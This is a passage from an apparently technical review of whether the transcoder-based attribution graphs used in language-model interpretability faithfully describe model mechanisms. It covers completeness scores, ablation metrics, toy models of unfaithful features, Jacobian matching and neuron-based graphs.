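Researchers also use completeness to measure how much of a graph they lose when they prune it. They recalculate the score after pruning and count every removed node as an error. Ameisen and colleagues give the results for an acronym prompt at four pruning thresholds. Each threshold is the share of total influence that the remaining nodes must account for.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
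|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, about 30% of the influence-weighted input to the remaining nodes comes from error nodes or nodes that pruning removed. Someone who predicts an intervention's effects by following the edges in the pruned graph will miss any that pass through the removed nodes. Rerunning the local replacement model avoids this problem, because pruning changes only the graph.

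The diagrams in published case studies usually show even less. Researchers group some of the remaining features into supernodes and leave out others they consider uninteresting, such as features for "this is a math problem" in a graph about addition. Ameisen and colleagues don't score these smaller diagrams because they omit necessary but uninteresting parts of the computation. A completeness score reported with a case study may therefore apply to a much larger graph than the one shown.

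Other papers do score the smaller diagrams. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), also by Birardi and Paulo, uses versions of completeness and replacement that count only the features a researcher has grouped. *DifFRACT* measures completeness by how much is left unexplained after it drops weak edges and prunes the graph. A low score by these definitions may come from what the researcher chose to include rather than from poor transcoders.

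### Old transcoders on a changed model

Training transcoders takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to reuse them after changing the model. *Circuit-Diff* tests this with single-fact edits, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The median drop in replacement was about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06. Replacement also fell on rephrased prompts about the edited fact.

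A single damaged step can produce this pattern. Suppose an error-free path runs through four features to a logit, and then an error node begins to supply 30% of the first feature's input. The replacement score falls by 0.3 because the whole path depends on that feature. The completeness score falls by only 0.06 because just one of the five nodes receives input directly from an error node. In *Circuit-Diff*, the editing method changed the MLPs in layers 3 to 10, and much of the information about the fact probably had to pass through them.

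Further training of the CLT on the edited model hardly helped. This training used general Wikipedia text and stopped when the replacement model predicted that text as well as it had before the edit. All 20 runs met this condition at the first check, after 100 training steps, but the graphs for prompts about the edited fact still had low scores. Average performance on general text therefore did not reveal the large failure on those prompts.

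The replacement score on the edited prompts fell from 0.47 after one edit to 0.36 after ten edits to the same model, then stayed near 0.35 up to a thousand edits. The completeness score fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

Anyone who reuses old transcoders should therefore check replacement scores on prompts where the old and new models behave differently. Even a good score there would show only that the old features still reconstruct the new MLPs' outputs. *Circuit-Diff* also ran interventions, but in the unedited model, so they don't test how well the old CLT predicts effects in the edited one.

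### Ablating everything outside a circuit

An older kind of score does involve an intervention. Before attribution graphs, researchers usually looked for a circuit, which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes as the smallest part of a model that behaves like the whole model on some task. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the original behaviour remains. They call this the circuit's faithfulness, which differs from the mechanistic faithfulness of a replacement model.

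The best-known example is a circuit in GPT-2 for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the answer is "Mary". Its score is the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that survives the ablation:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{ablated}}}{m_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $m$ is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, measured in the ablated model or the full one. The score can exceed 100%. For example, if the circuit adds 5 to this difference and everything else subtracts 1, the full model's difference is 4, and removing everything else gives 5/4, or 125%.

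Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation. They list six choices a researcher has to make, including what to ablate, which values to replace it with, and at which token positions. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

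The replacement value affects the score because it determines what information ablation removes. Suppose the right name leads by 6 logits, 4 from the circuit and 2 from a component outside it that contributes the same amount on every prompt in the task. Setting that component to zero leaves a lead of 4, a score of 67%. Replacing it with its average, or with its value on another prompt, leaves the lead at 6, a score of 100%. The blog post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes the same problem for any part of a network that is constant on the task but not zero.

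The result also depends on whether researchers ablate nodes or edges. If they ablate only the nodes outside the circuit, the nodes inside it can still affect each other through connections the circuit doesn't include. Ablating every edge outside the circuit blocks those connections, which makes the test stricter. In the GPT-2 example, the original researchers described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes.

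Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines the task, and they don't conclude that one of these methods is correct. Replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences preserves what those sentences have in common, such as their grammar, so the circuit has to supply only what varies. If everything outside the circuit is set to zero instead, the circuit also has to supply the grammar.

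In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged these concerns. They mostly change a few features at a time and leave the rest of the model in place, so they don't have to choose values for thousands of other components. They also object to judging a mechanism by whether the model needs it, since several mechanisms may contribute to the same answer. But their experiments require similar choices, such as how strongly to suppress a feature and over which range of layers.

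A high circuit score doesn't validate the edge weights in an attribution graph. When researchers keep a set of components and ablate the rest, the underlying model computes how the remaining components affect one another, without using the graph's edge weights. Doubling every weight wouldn't change the score if the selected components stayed the same.

### Which scores bear on interventions

In two studies, scores computed without interventions did not improve together with results on intervention tests, which is evidence that they are not good substitutes for those tests. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger CLTs for the 18-layer model did better on all four of these scores but, as described earlier, did not predict the effects of interventions more faithfully.

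*Turn-Averaged SAEs*, the other study, scored graphs of 300 conversations. Completeness and replacement both rose as the conversations grew from two turns to six, but in the study's intervention tests, described earlier, the correlation between edge weights and the size of the measured effects weakened. The paper suggests two possible explanations for the higher scores, neither of which would make an edge more accurate. Longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or embeddings may account for a smaller share of the influence.

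| Score | What researchers change in the underlying model | Bearing on predicted interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Nothing | Indirect: a large error leaves part of the MLPs' response unmodelled |
| Next-token agreement | All MLPs, replaced by transcoders | Weak: the transcoders have to cope with their own errors |
| Completeness and replacement | Nothing | Indirect: shows how much of the graph depends on error nodes |
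| Circuit faithfulness | Everything outside the circuit | Tests which components are enough, not the effect of changing one |
| Correlation of influence with ablation effects | One feature at a time | Direct, but mostly for the order of the effects |
| Layerwise cosine similarity and NMSE | One feature or direction at a time | Direct, for both direction and size |

Low completeness and replacement scores are more informative than high ones. Error nodes stay constant in the local replacement model, so if most of the influence on an answer comes from them, the graph will predict little or no response to many interventions that would change the underlying model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to find prompts on which their method works poorly. A high score rules out this problem with error nodes, but the features that replaced them may still respond to interventions differently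 from the MLPs.

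## Can a graph match the model's behaviour and describe the wrong mechanism?

Two programs can sort lists in different ways and always return the same result. One might swap neighbouring items until the list is in order, while the other repeatedly picks out the smallest item left. We couldn't tell from the sorted lists which program was running, but altering the computer's memory halfway through could make their results differ. Olah (2025) uses sorting in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* to ask why we should expect a transcoder to learn the same mechanism as the MLP it imitates.

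As described earlier, a transcoder can reconstruct an MLP's output perfectly and still respond wrongly to an intervention. Ameisen and colleagues accept that such a transcoder might have learned a fundamentally different function from the MLP's. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse that researchers study to learn about humans. Findings about mice apply to humans only where the two work alike, and the same is true of findings about the replacement model and the original model.

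Olah also gives a reason why transcoders can't diverge too far from the model's mechanism. Each one starts from the true residual stream and has to predict the true result after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to leave the memory in the same state after every step would probably have to be the same program. But Olah also built a toy model showing that some divergence is possible even within one step.

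### A feature for one data point

The toy network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number, one for positive values and one for negative values:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input therefore affects only its own output. Olah trained transcoders to imitate this network on lists in which each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. They recovered the network's neurons almost exactly. He then made one list, $p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots]$, appear again and again in the training data. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature:

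$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

The constants $\lambda$ and $b$ determine how strongly the feature responds and where it switches on. For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, its activation on $p$ is 3 − 2 = 1, so it writes all three 1s to the output by itself. It stays inactive on any list whose first three numbers sum to 2 or less, which includes almost all other lists. The transcoder still had ordinary features for these three numbers, but they no longer responded to $p$.

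Olah calls this a datapoint feature. This network processes $p$ like any other list, so the feature is incorrect here. It would be correct if the network had memorised $p$, as real models very likely do with some of their training data.

The penalty on active features makes the extra feature worthwhile. The transcoder needs three active features to reproduce $p$ without the extra feature, but only one with it. If each active feature adds $s$ to the training loss and $p$ makes up a fraction $f$ of the data, memorising $p$ lowers the average loss by $2fs$. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, memorisation depended on their product, consistent with this formula.

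We now change only the first number in $p$. The table shows the first three outputs of the true network and of the datapoint feature with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$.

| First input | True network | Datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 0.9 | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| 0 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The two agree perfectly on $p$, so a graph for $p$ would have no error node. But for every change in the table, the predicted change has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the true change and an NMSE of 2, twice the error of predicting no change.

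We can see the same mistake in the Jacobians, which for these three numbers are

$$J_{\text{true}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{datapoint}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

According to the graph, the second and third inputs help to produce the first output, but in the network they have no effect on it. The calculation leaves out the transcoder's ordinary features, which might switch back on after a large change and correct part of the error.

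Olah asks readers to treat this work as very preliminary, but the example shows that a sparse transcoder can memorise something the underlying network didn't. Training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian largely removed the problem in this example.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested transcoders on another network with known features. The transcoder's reconstruction error was only 0.01, but its features' output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, or an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder did worse, with an error of 0.038 and a cosine similarity of 0.465. Imitating the MLP's computation therefore seems to recover its features better than reconstructing its activations does, but the transcoder's features still differed substantially from the true ones despite its 1% error.

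### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

Olah's argument about matching the memory after every step is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder has to reproduce every layer's output, but it can do so with features from earlier layers instead of computing it from the layer's own input.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small network in which a CLT uses this freedom to skip a step. They published the study on the forum LessWrong, and the 2026 ICML machine learning conference also lists it. The network takes four inputs, each either 1 (true) or −1 (false), and computes

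$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they knew the mechanism. The first MLP has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second MLP has one neuron, which reads their outputs:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

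For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), $e$ and $g$ are 1 while $f$ and $h$ are 0. The second MLP therefore computes $i = 2 - 1 = 1$, which means the whole expression is true. If only one XOR is true, the four neurons sum to 1 and $i$ is 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both MLPs perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used eight features in the first layer as a lookup table and none in the second. Four of the eight activated on the four inputs for which the expression is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each activated in a case where one XOR was false, and set the matching intermediate values to zero.

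A PLT trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but kept the two steps. Its second-layer features took input only from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and activated only when the expression was true.

We can tell the two accounts apart by erasing $e$ from the residual stream between the MLPs. The table shows the final value $i$ for the input (1, −1, 1, −1). It assumes that the PLT has a feature that, like the real neuron, switches on only when the intermediate values add up to more than 1.

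| Change | True network | Two-step PLT | One-step CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Erase $e$ after the first MLP | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The CLT computes the answer directly from the inputs, so erasing $e$ doesn't change its answer. But erasing $e$ in the original model changes the answer from 1 to 0.

An ordinary suppression test might not reveal this. Suppose we suppress the lookup feature for this input by removing only what it writes to the first MLP's output ($e$ and $g$). The real second MLP then has nothing to respond to, so $i$ falls to 0. A researcher who expected the answer to weaken would count this as support for the graph. But the CLT predicts that $i$ stays at 1, because the experiment left the feature's direct contribution to the second MLP in place. To notice the error, the researcher would have to compare the result with a prediction for that range of layers, not just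 check that suppressing the feature weakens the answer.

### Why the CLT's loss is lower with the shortcut

Training penalises active features, but an active feature can write to later layers with little additional penalty. Counting features in the Boolean network shows how much a CLT can reduce the penalty this way.

If a transcoder used the network's own neurons as features, an average of 1.25 would be active per input, because each of the five neurons is active on four of the 16 inputs. A lookup table could have fewer active features by using one for each of the 12 inputs on which any neuron is active. In a PLT, these features would handle only the first MLP, and the four inputs with a true answer would each need another active feature in the second layer, so the average would be 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. In a CLT, the lookup features could also write the final answer, so the average would be 0.75.

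The trained CLT didn't learn this ideal table, since it used about two active features per input. But it made the same saving by leaving the second layer empty.

Many CLTs also pay a penalty for the size of their decoder vectors. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty for feature $i$ in layer $\ell$ is proportional to

$$\tanh\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all of the feature's decoder vectors end to end and $c$ is a constant. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length √9 = 3, while nine separate features would have a total length of 9. The tanh function also flattens out for large values, which makes the additional decoders cheaper still. Some CLTs have no such penalty and simply allow a fixed number of active features, so extra decoders cost them nothing.

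However, the joined vector may not be the main cause. A reader of the study had trained CLTs on Qwen 3 with a penalty that adds up the separate lengths of the decoder vectors. The change made little difference to how the active features were spread across layers.

A lookup table also becomes impractical as the task grows. The network needs two neurons for each XOR and one for the final step. A table needs a feature for every combination of inputs that makes the answer true, and the number of these combinations doubles with each XOR. With ten XORs, the network would have 21 neurons and the table at least 1,024 features. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts like theirs may be infeasible in larger models. A CLT might still use them for the combinations that appear most often in its training data, since reducing the average loss doesn't require a complete table.

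### Is faithfulness the same as generalising to new data?

Readers on LessWrong objected to the researchers' argument. One wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the network gave different outputs, and suggested trying numbers other than 1 and −1. This reader thought faithfulness was really about generalising to data unlike the training data.

An idealised lookup feature shows what such a test might find. To recognise (1, −1, 1, −1), the feature could compute $a - b + c - d$, which is 4 for that input and at most 2 for any of the other 15. With a threshold of 2.5 and its output divided by 4, it writes 1 on the input it recognises. If we set $a$ to 0, the true answer is 0, because $e$ is 0 and $g$ alone isn't enough, but the lookup feature computes 3 and writes 0.75.

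Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on other data, but he considers faithfulness a stronger requirement. His example is two models that both multiply any numbers perfectly but have different internal circuits. One adds $x$ to itself $y$ times, and the other uses the method taught in school. The reader replied that unfaithfulness mattered to him only if it led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar data.

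The other objection was that a one-layer CLT might count as faithful if it always gave the right output. Lange answered that it would still be unfaithful, because the real circuit has two steps. A CLT is meant to show how the model solved the task, not just to reconstruct its activations.

Erasing $e$ while $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1 puts the network in a state that no inputs can produce. A one-step CLT could therefore be right for every possible input, including fractional ones, and still mispredict this intervention. Lange is right that testing new prompts isn't enough to show that a graph is faithful. We can still keep the reader's practical standard, that an explanation should make correct predictions, if we count changed internal states as new data and test predictions about them too.

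It may not be possible, or necessary, to rule out every difference in mechanism. If two accounts agree about the effects of changing any feature at any layer, their remaining differences don't matter for interventions on features. But researchers can test only a few of those changes, and a CLT that has skipped a step doesn't contain the intermediate feature they would need to change.

### Copenhagen and Denmark

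A single CLT feature describes several layers well if they add to the same signal independently, as in the earlier parallel model. Lange and colleagues distinguish this from a circuit in which one layer writes a different signal that a later layer reads and transforms. To tell the two cases apart, they suggest blocking the connection between the layers. If the behaviour persists, the layers were probably working in parallel, and if it breaks, the model needed the intermediate step.

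The graphs for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" show how hard it can be to separate the two cases. The PLT graph has a long path of Copenhagen features that the CLT combines into features in layer 1. Much of this path looks like harmless repetition, but a set of Copenhagen features in the PLT graph also activates a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over several layers.

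The CLT graph shows none of this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues say that the CLT is unfaithful here to the extent that the underlying model performs the same exchange. The PLT graph can't show whether it does, because that graph also describes a replacement model.

The two graphs predict different effects from weakening Denmark in a middle layer. If the reinforcement is real, Copenhagen should also weaken in later layers. If the CLT graph is complete, the later Copenhagen activity comes directly from layer 1 and should hardly change. Researchers could test this in the underlying model using the PLT's Denmark feature, since the CLT may have no separate Denmark feature in that layer.

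### Evidence from language models

Researchers can tell for certain whether a transcoder learned the wrong mechanism in a toy network, because they know what each weight does. They usually have no known mechanism to compare with in a language model, so the evidence there is much less direct.

If CLTs tend to skip steps, their early layers should have more active features than later ones. Lange and colleagues found that on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer, the CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In PLTs they trained similarly, the numbers were about the same across layers, so the difference probably didn't come from the activations themselves.

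The pattern was different in the larger Qwen3-8B-Base. Zhuo and colleagues found that their CLT used the most features in layer 16, with 14.4 active on average, where reconstruction was hardest. But it also used 13.8 in layer 3, more than the difficulty of reconstructing that layer would suggest, and only 0.9 in the last layer. Like Lange and colleagues, they attribute this to the small penalty for letting early features write to later layers. This supports the idea that early features take over some of the later layers' computation, but not that most of the computation collapses into the first layer.

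Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, using public transcoders. In the CLT graphs, nearly all the contribution to the most likely next token came from features in the first two layers, whereas in the PLT graphs it built up roughly evenly with depth. Different groups had trained the two sets of transcoders, so the design may not explain the whole difference. An early feature that correctly represents a signal lasting many layers would also produce the CLT pattern, so we can't tell from a feature's layer alone whether the CLT skipped anything.

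The most detailed example comes from the MIT licence, a software licence that appears in many places online. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". The PLT graph attributes this to two groups of features. One promotes any form of "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. Together they produce "sell" with a probability of nearly 100%.

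The verb features aren't specific to the licence. They responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and to none of 20 control prompts. Setting them to −0.7 times their original value changed Gemma's prediction from "sell" to "selling". A similar intervention on an invented licence also shifted predictions from present-tense verbs to words ending in "-ing".

Lange and colleagues couldn't find these verb features in the CLT. In its graph, the features for "sell" receive most of their input from the first two layers, where many features represent individual words or are active on every input. A reader of the CLT graph would conclude that Gemma had simply memorised the licence, while a reader of the PLT graph would conclude that it was applying general grammar with some memorised corrections.

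The researchers changed the verb features in Gemma itself, which is good evidence that these features affect its output. The interventions don't show that the CLT's whole account is wrong. One reader objected that the CLT might just have missed one middle-layer feature in this case. Lange replied that this was the point, because the training loss encourages CLTs to miss such features. The study can't yet show how often that happens, and its researchers accept that the PLT could instead be showing steps that Gemma doesn't perform.

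We might also expect datapoint features, like those in Olah's toy model, for a repeated text such as the MIT licence. A transcoder could learn to recognise the licence because it appears so often, even if the model predicts the words by general rules. However, this explanation doesn't fit easily with a result Lange mentions, that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, which should be the simplest to reproduce. His group hasn't been able to explain why.

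The mismatch that Shabalin and Piotrowski found between Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B could be another sign of unfaithful features. But Olah warns that even a good transcoder shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly. When a model spreads one feature over ten neurons, those neurons also respond slightly to other features, and a transcoder doesn't need to reproduce these small responses.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter for the model's output. They kept only some of the original neurons and trained a linear map to adjust the result. This method matched the model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, although its reconstruction error was much higher.

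Researchers already know part of the mechanism language models use for a few tasks. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses one of these tasks to check a CLT trained on GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a year later than 1711. Earlier work had found neurons that favour years after the starting year and suppress years before it.

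The CLT found features related to comparing numbers, but several didn't depend on the starting year as the neurons did. One of the most influential features favoured endings above 60 and could favour 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 1706 to 1714 and favoured endings between 10 and 30.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the CLT learned a different mechanism. Because a feature always writes the same vector, the starting year can change how strongly the feature favours 62 but can't make it favour 95 instead. Several features active for different starting years could still produce the right comparison together. Goodfire also selected the features using only the prompt about 1711, so features that matter for later starting years may be missing. A stronger test would add up the contributions of all the active features for each starting year, then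 suppress those features in GPT-2 and check whether its predictions change as expected.

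## What makes the explanations more faithful?

Ordinary transcoder training does not measure how the output responds to a change, so a datapoint feature could lower the loss in the absolute-value network. Olah proposes adding this response to the training objective. Other researchers have tried making features more like the model's neurons, building graphs directly from those neurons, changing the transcoder's design, or training language models with sparse neurons from the start.

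### Matching the Jacobian

Jacobian matching penalises the difference between the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder on each training input:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

The subscript $F$ stands for the Frobenius norm, so this expression is the sum of the squares of every entry in the difference.

The Jacobian is a sensible target because it doesn't depend on arbitrary details of the weights. Two layers compute the same thing if one lists its neurons in a different order, or doubles a ReLU neuron's input weights and halves its output weights. For a layer of ReLU neurons with input weights $e_i$ and output weights $d_i$, the Jacobian is

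$$J(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{\top}$$

Neither of those changes affects this sum. It also reflects which neurons are active together on each input.

Computing the full penalty would be very expensive. The residual stream of Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 numbers, so each MLP's Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries for every token. Olah instead measures how differently the two layers respond to a random vector $v$:

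$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|^2 = \|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

This holds if the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Using random vectors of a different length only adds a constant factor. Backpropagation computes the two responses efficiently, without building either matrix.

We can check the formula on the three repeated numbers in Olah's network. The Jacobians of the true network and the datapoint feature differ by 1 in each of the six off-diagonal entries, so the penalty is 6. If each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 at random, all three signs agree a quarter of the time, and the squared difference is then 12. Otherwise it is 4. The average is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6, which equals the penalty.

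In Olah's network, this penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the ordinary features for the three repeated numbers still pointed in slightly wrong directions.

A transcoder can also lower the penalty without learning the right mechanism, a problem similar to what researchers who study adversarial attacks call gradient masking. Olah observed features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have a steep slope. For example, suppose a feature has an encoder weight of 100, a bias of −99.9 and a decoder weight of 0.01. At $x = 1$ its activation is only 0.1 and it adds 0.001 to the output, but its slope is 100 × 0.01 = 1, the same as a correct feature for $x$ would have. The feature turns off as soon as $x$ falls to 0.999. The Jacobians could therefore match at $x = 1$ even though the transcoder predicts that setting $x$ to 0 would barely change the output.

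A sparsity penalty proportional to activation barely penalises features that activate weakly. Olah found that a tanh penalty, which comes closer to counting active features, helped significantly. He also suggests penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the product of its encoder and decoder vectors' lengths.

A perfect match may not be desirable if the model uses superposition. For a feature spread over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value and nine small ones. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix responds along each of its main directions. Suppose the large value is 3 and the small ones are each 1. A transcoder that captured the feature exactly and ignored everything else would still have a penalty of 9, the sum of the squares of the small values, which is as large as the square of the feature's own value. Reducing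 the penalty to zero would take nine more features that explain nothing about the prompt.

But the underlying model will still respond slightly if we change the MLP's input along one of those nine directions, and a transcoder that leaves them out will predict no change. So the best transcoder for understanding a mechanism may not be the best one for predicting the exact size of every effect.

### How closely do existing transcoders match?

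Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the match on open language models. They used the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (J_{\text{MLP}})_{ij}\,(J_{\text{TC}})_{ij}}{\|J_{\text{MLP}}\|_F\,\|J_{\text{TC}}\|_F}$$

They took this measure from Anthropic's work on sparse mixtures of linear transforms, an alternative to transcoders. They averaged it over 64 web texts of 128 tokens, leaving out the first three tokens of each. Gemma 3 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the stream. The researchers undid this rescaling because fewer than ten neurons or features would otherwise have dominated the score in many layers.

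The paper reports results for six of Google's Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 3 models. (It is inconsistent about which six. The text gives two each for the 4B, 12B and 27B models, while a table lists two each for 1B and 4B and one each for 12B and 27B.) In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was about 0.3. Neuron features, which closely match a single MLP neuron, reached the same score on their own, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. The late layers of all six transcoders showed the same pattern.

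For comparison, the researchers kept only the MLP's most active neurons at each token, as many as the transcoder had active features. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than these neurons. In those layers, a few dozen of the model's own neurons therefore approximated its response to small changes better than a transcoder with 262,144 features.

An alignment of 0.3 is low. Even if we rescaled the transcoder's responses by the best possible constant, 1 − 0.3² = 91% of the squared error would remain for small changes in random directions. The cosine similarities of 0.6 to 0.8 that Ameisen and colleagues found one layer after a change are higher, but they include the change that the residual stream carries forward in both models, whereas the Jacobian here covers only the MLP.

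No transcoder could reach an alignment of 1 anyway. With 47 active features, its Jacobian can respond along at most 47 directions, while the MLP's may respond along thousands. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the highest possible score for $k$ active features from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the MLP's Jacobian, sorted from largest to smallest:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

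In the example with one singular value of 3 and nine of 1, a single feature could reach at most √(9/18) ≈ 0.71. In Gemma, the sparse set of neurons got most of the way to this limit. The gap between transcoders and neurons is therefore a fairer measure of what transcoders miss than the gap between 0.3 and 1.

In the same paper, however, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than an equal number of neurons when 10 to 100 were active per token. The two results are compatible. A transcoder feature can combine the outputs of many neurons, which shrinks the error node and so raises the replacement score, but the feature may still respond to a change differently from those neurons. Keeping only the top neurons preserves their true responses but puts the outputs of all the other neurons in the error node.

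The alignment score is the more relevant of the two for predicting interventions, although it covers only very small changes and one layer at a time. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that they did not test faithfulness under interventions, so their results don't show that a neuron graph would predict the effect of suppressing a feature more accurately than a transcoder graph would.

We also can't dismiss every feature that doesn't match a neuron as an artefact. When the researchers trained two transcoders of about 262,000 features that differed only in their random starting weights, about 20,000 features appeared in both, and over 60% of these were neuron features. But in a similar pair with JumpReLU activations, about 67,000 features appeared in both, while the dictionary contained only 13,000 neuron features. Most of the shared features in that pair must therefore reflect something else, which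 the paper doesn't explain.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) may also use their extra decoders to skip steps in the model's computation. In two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features that wrote more to later layers tended to be less similar to any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This is consistent with skipping steps, but resembling a neuron is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because a feature that correctly summarised several layers would also resemble no single neuron.

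### Removing the features that add numbers

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran interventions in one case study, on addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues had traced this ability largely to 28 neurons in layer 18. In a public transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write in the same directions as those neurons. They then removed different groups of features from the model's MLP output.

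| Removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| 63 features that closely match a neuron | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | No noticeable change |

The transcoder features capture most of what the neurons contribute. Removing the 24 less similar features along with the other 63 lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone, which casts doubt on Shabalin and Piotrowski's conclusion that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete training. The model may be able to lose part of the signal before it starts making mistakes, in which case the 24 features could carry some of the same signal as the rest. Subtracting the 63 features twice over lowered accuracy to 43.7%, as we would expect if accuracy depends on how much of the signal is removed.

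This case also shows why testing one group of features at a time can be misleading. An experiment that removed only the 24 features would seem to refute a graph that correctly gave them a role in performing addition.

### Pulling features towards neurons

If neuron features account for nearly all the alignment, one way to improve it is to create more of them. In ordinary training, many features hardly move from their random starting points, so a transcoder may lack a feature for some neuron only because no feature started near that neuron.

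Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore initialized each encoder vector to the direction of a randomly chosen neuron, plus a little noise. In a transcoder with about 256,000 features for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose encoder vector resembled a neuron's direction (a cosine above 0.5) from 11% to 92%. Training reached the same loss sooner and left fewer features that never activate. The method doesn't seem to make reconstruction worse.

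They also tried adding a training loss that pulls each feature's encoder and decoder towards a combination of four neurons. The resulting transcoder did worse on the usual measures. The fraction of variance unexplained rose by 0.018, and the replacement model's output moved further from the real model's. But the transcoder responded more accurately to small changes, because its Jacobians were better aligned than with ordinary training. Their alignment was close to that of the transcoder that started from neurons.

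A third design assigns each feature to a neuron and lets the feature activate only when that neuron is among the most active. Sixteen features share each neuron, so they can divide its meanings among them. The fraction of variance unexplained rose by 0.026, but the replacement model's output was slightly closer to the real model's than with the transcoder that only started from neurons.

We would expect some of the gain in alignment, since features that resemble neurons tend to have the neurons' slopes. Testing whether the gain carries over to larger changes would require the layerwise perturbation test, with an ordinary transcoder of the same size as a baseline.

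### Graphs built from neurons

A graph can also use the MLP's neurons as its nodes instead of transcoder features. This avoids the risk that a transcoder has learned a different mechanism from the MLP's. If the graph includes every neuron, it also needs no error nodes.

Neurons are harder to linearize because they don't have a fixed slope. An active transcoder feature with ReLU or JumpReLU always changes by the same amount when its preactivation rises by 1, whereas a neuron's change depends on its current preactivation. We therefore need a rule for approximating each neuron with a linear function, and the ordinary gradient is often a poor choice.

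Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs, layer by layer. The rules hold part of each nonlinear step constant:

| Part of the model | What the rule holds constant |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | The denominator |
| Attention | The attention weights |
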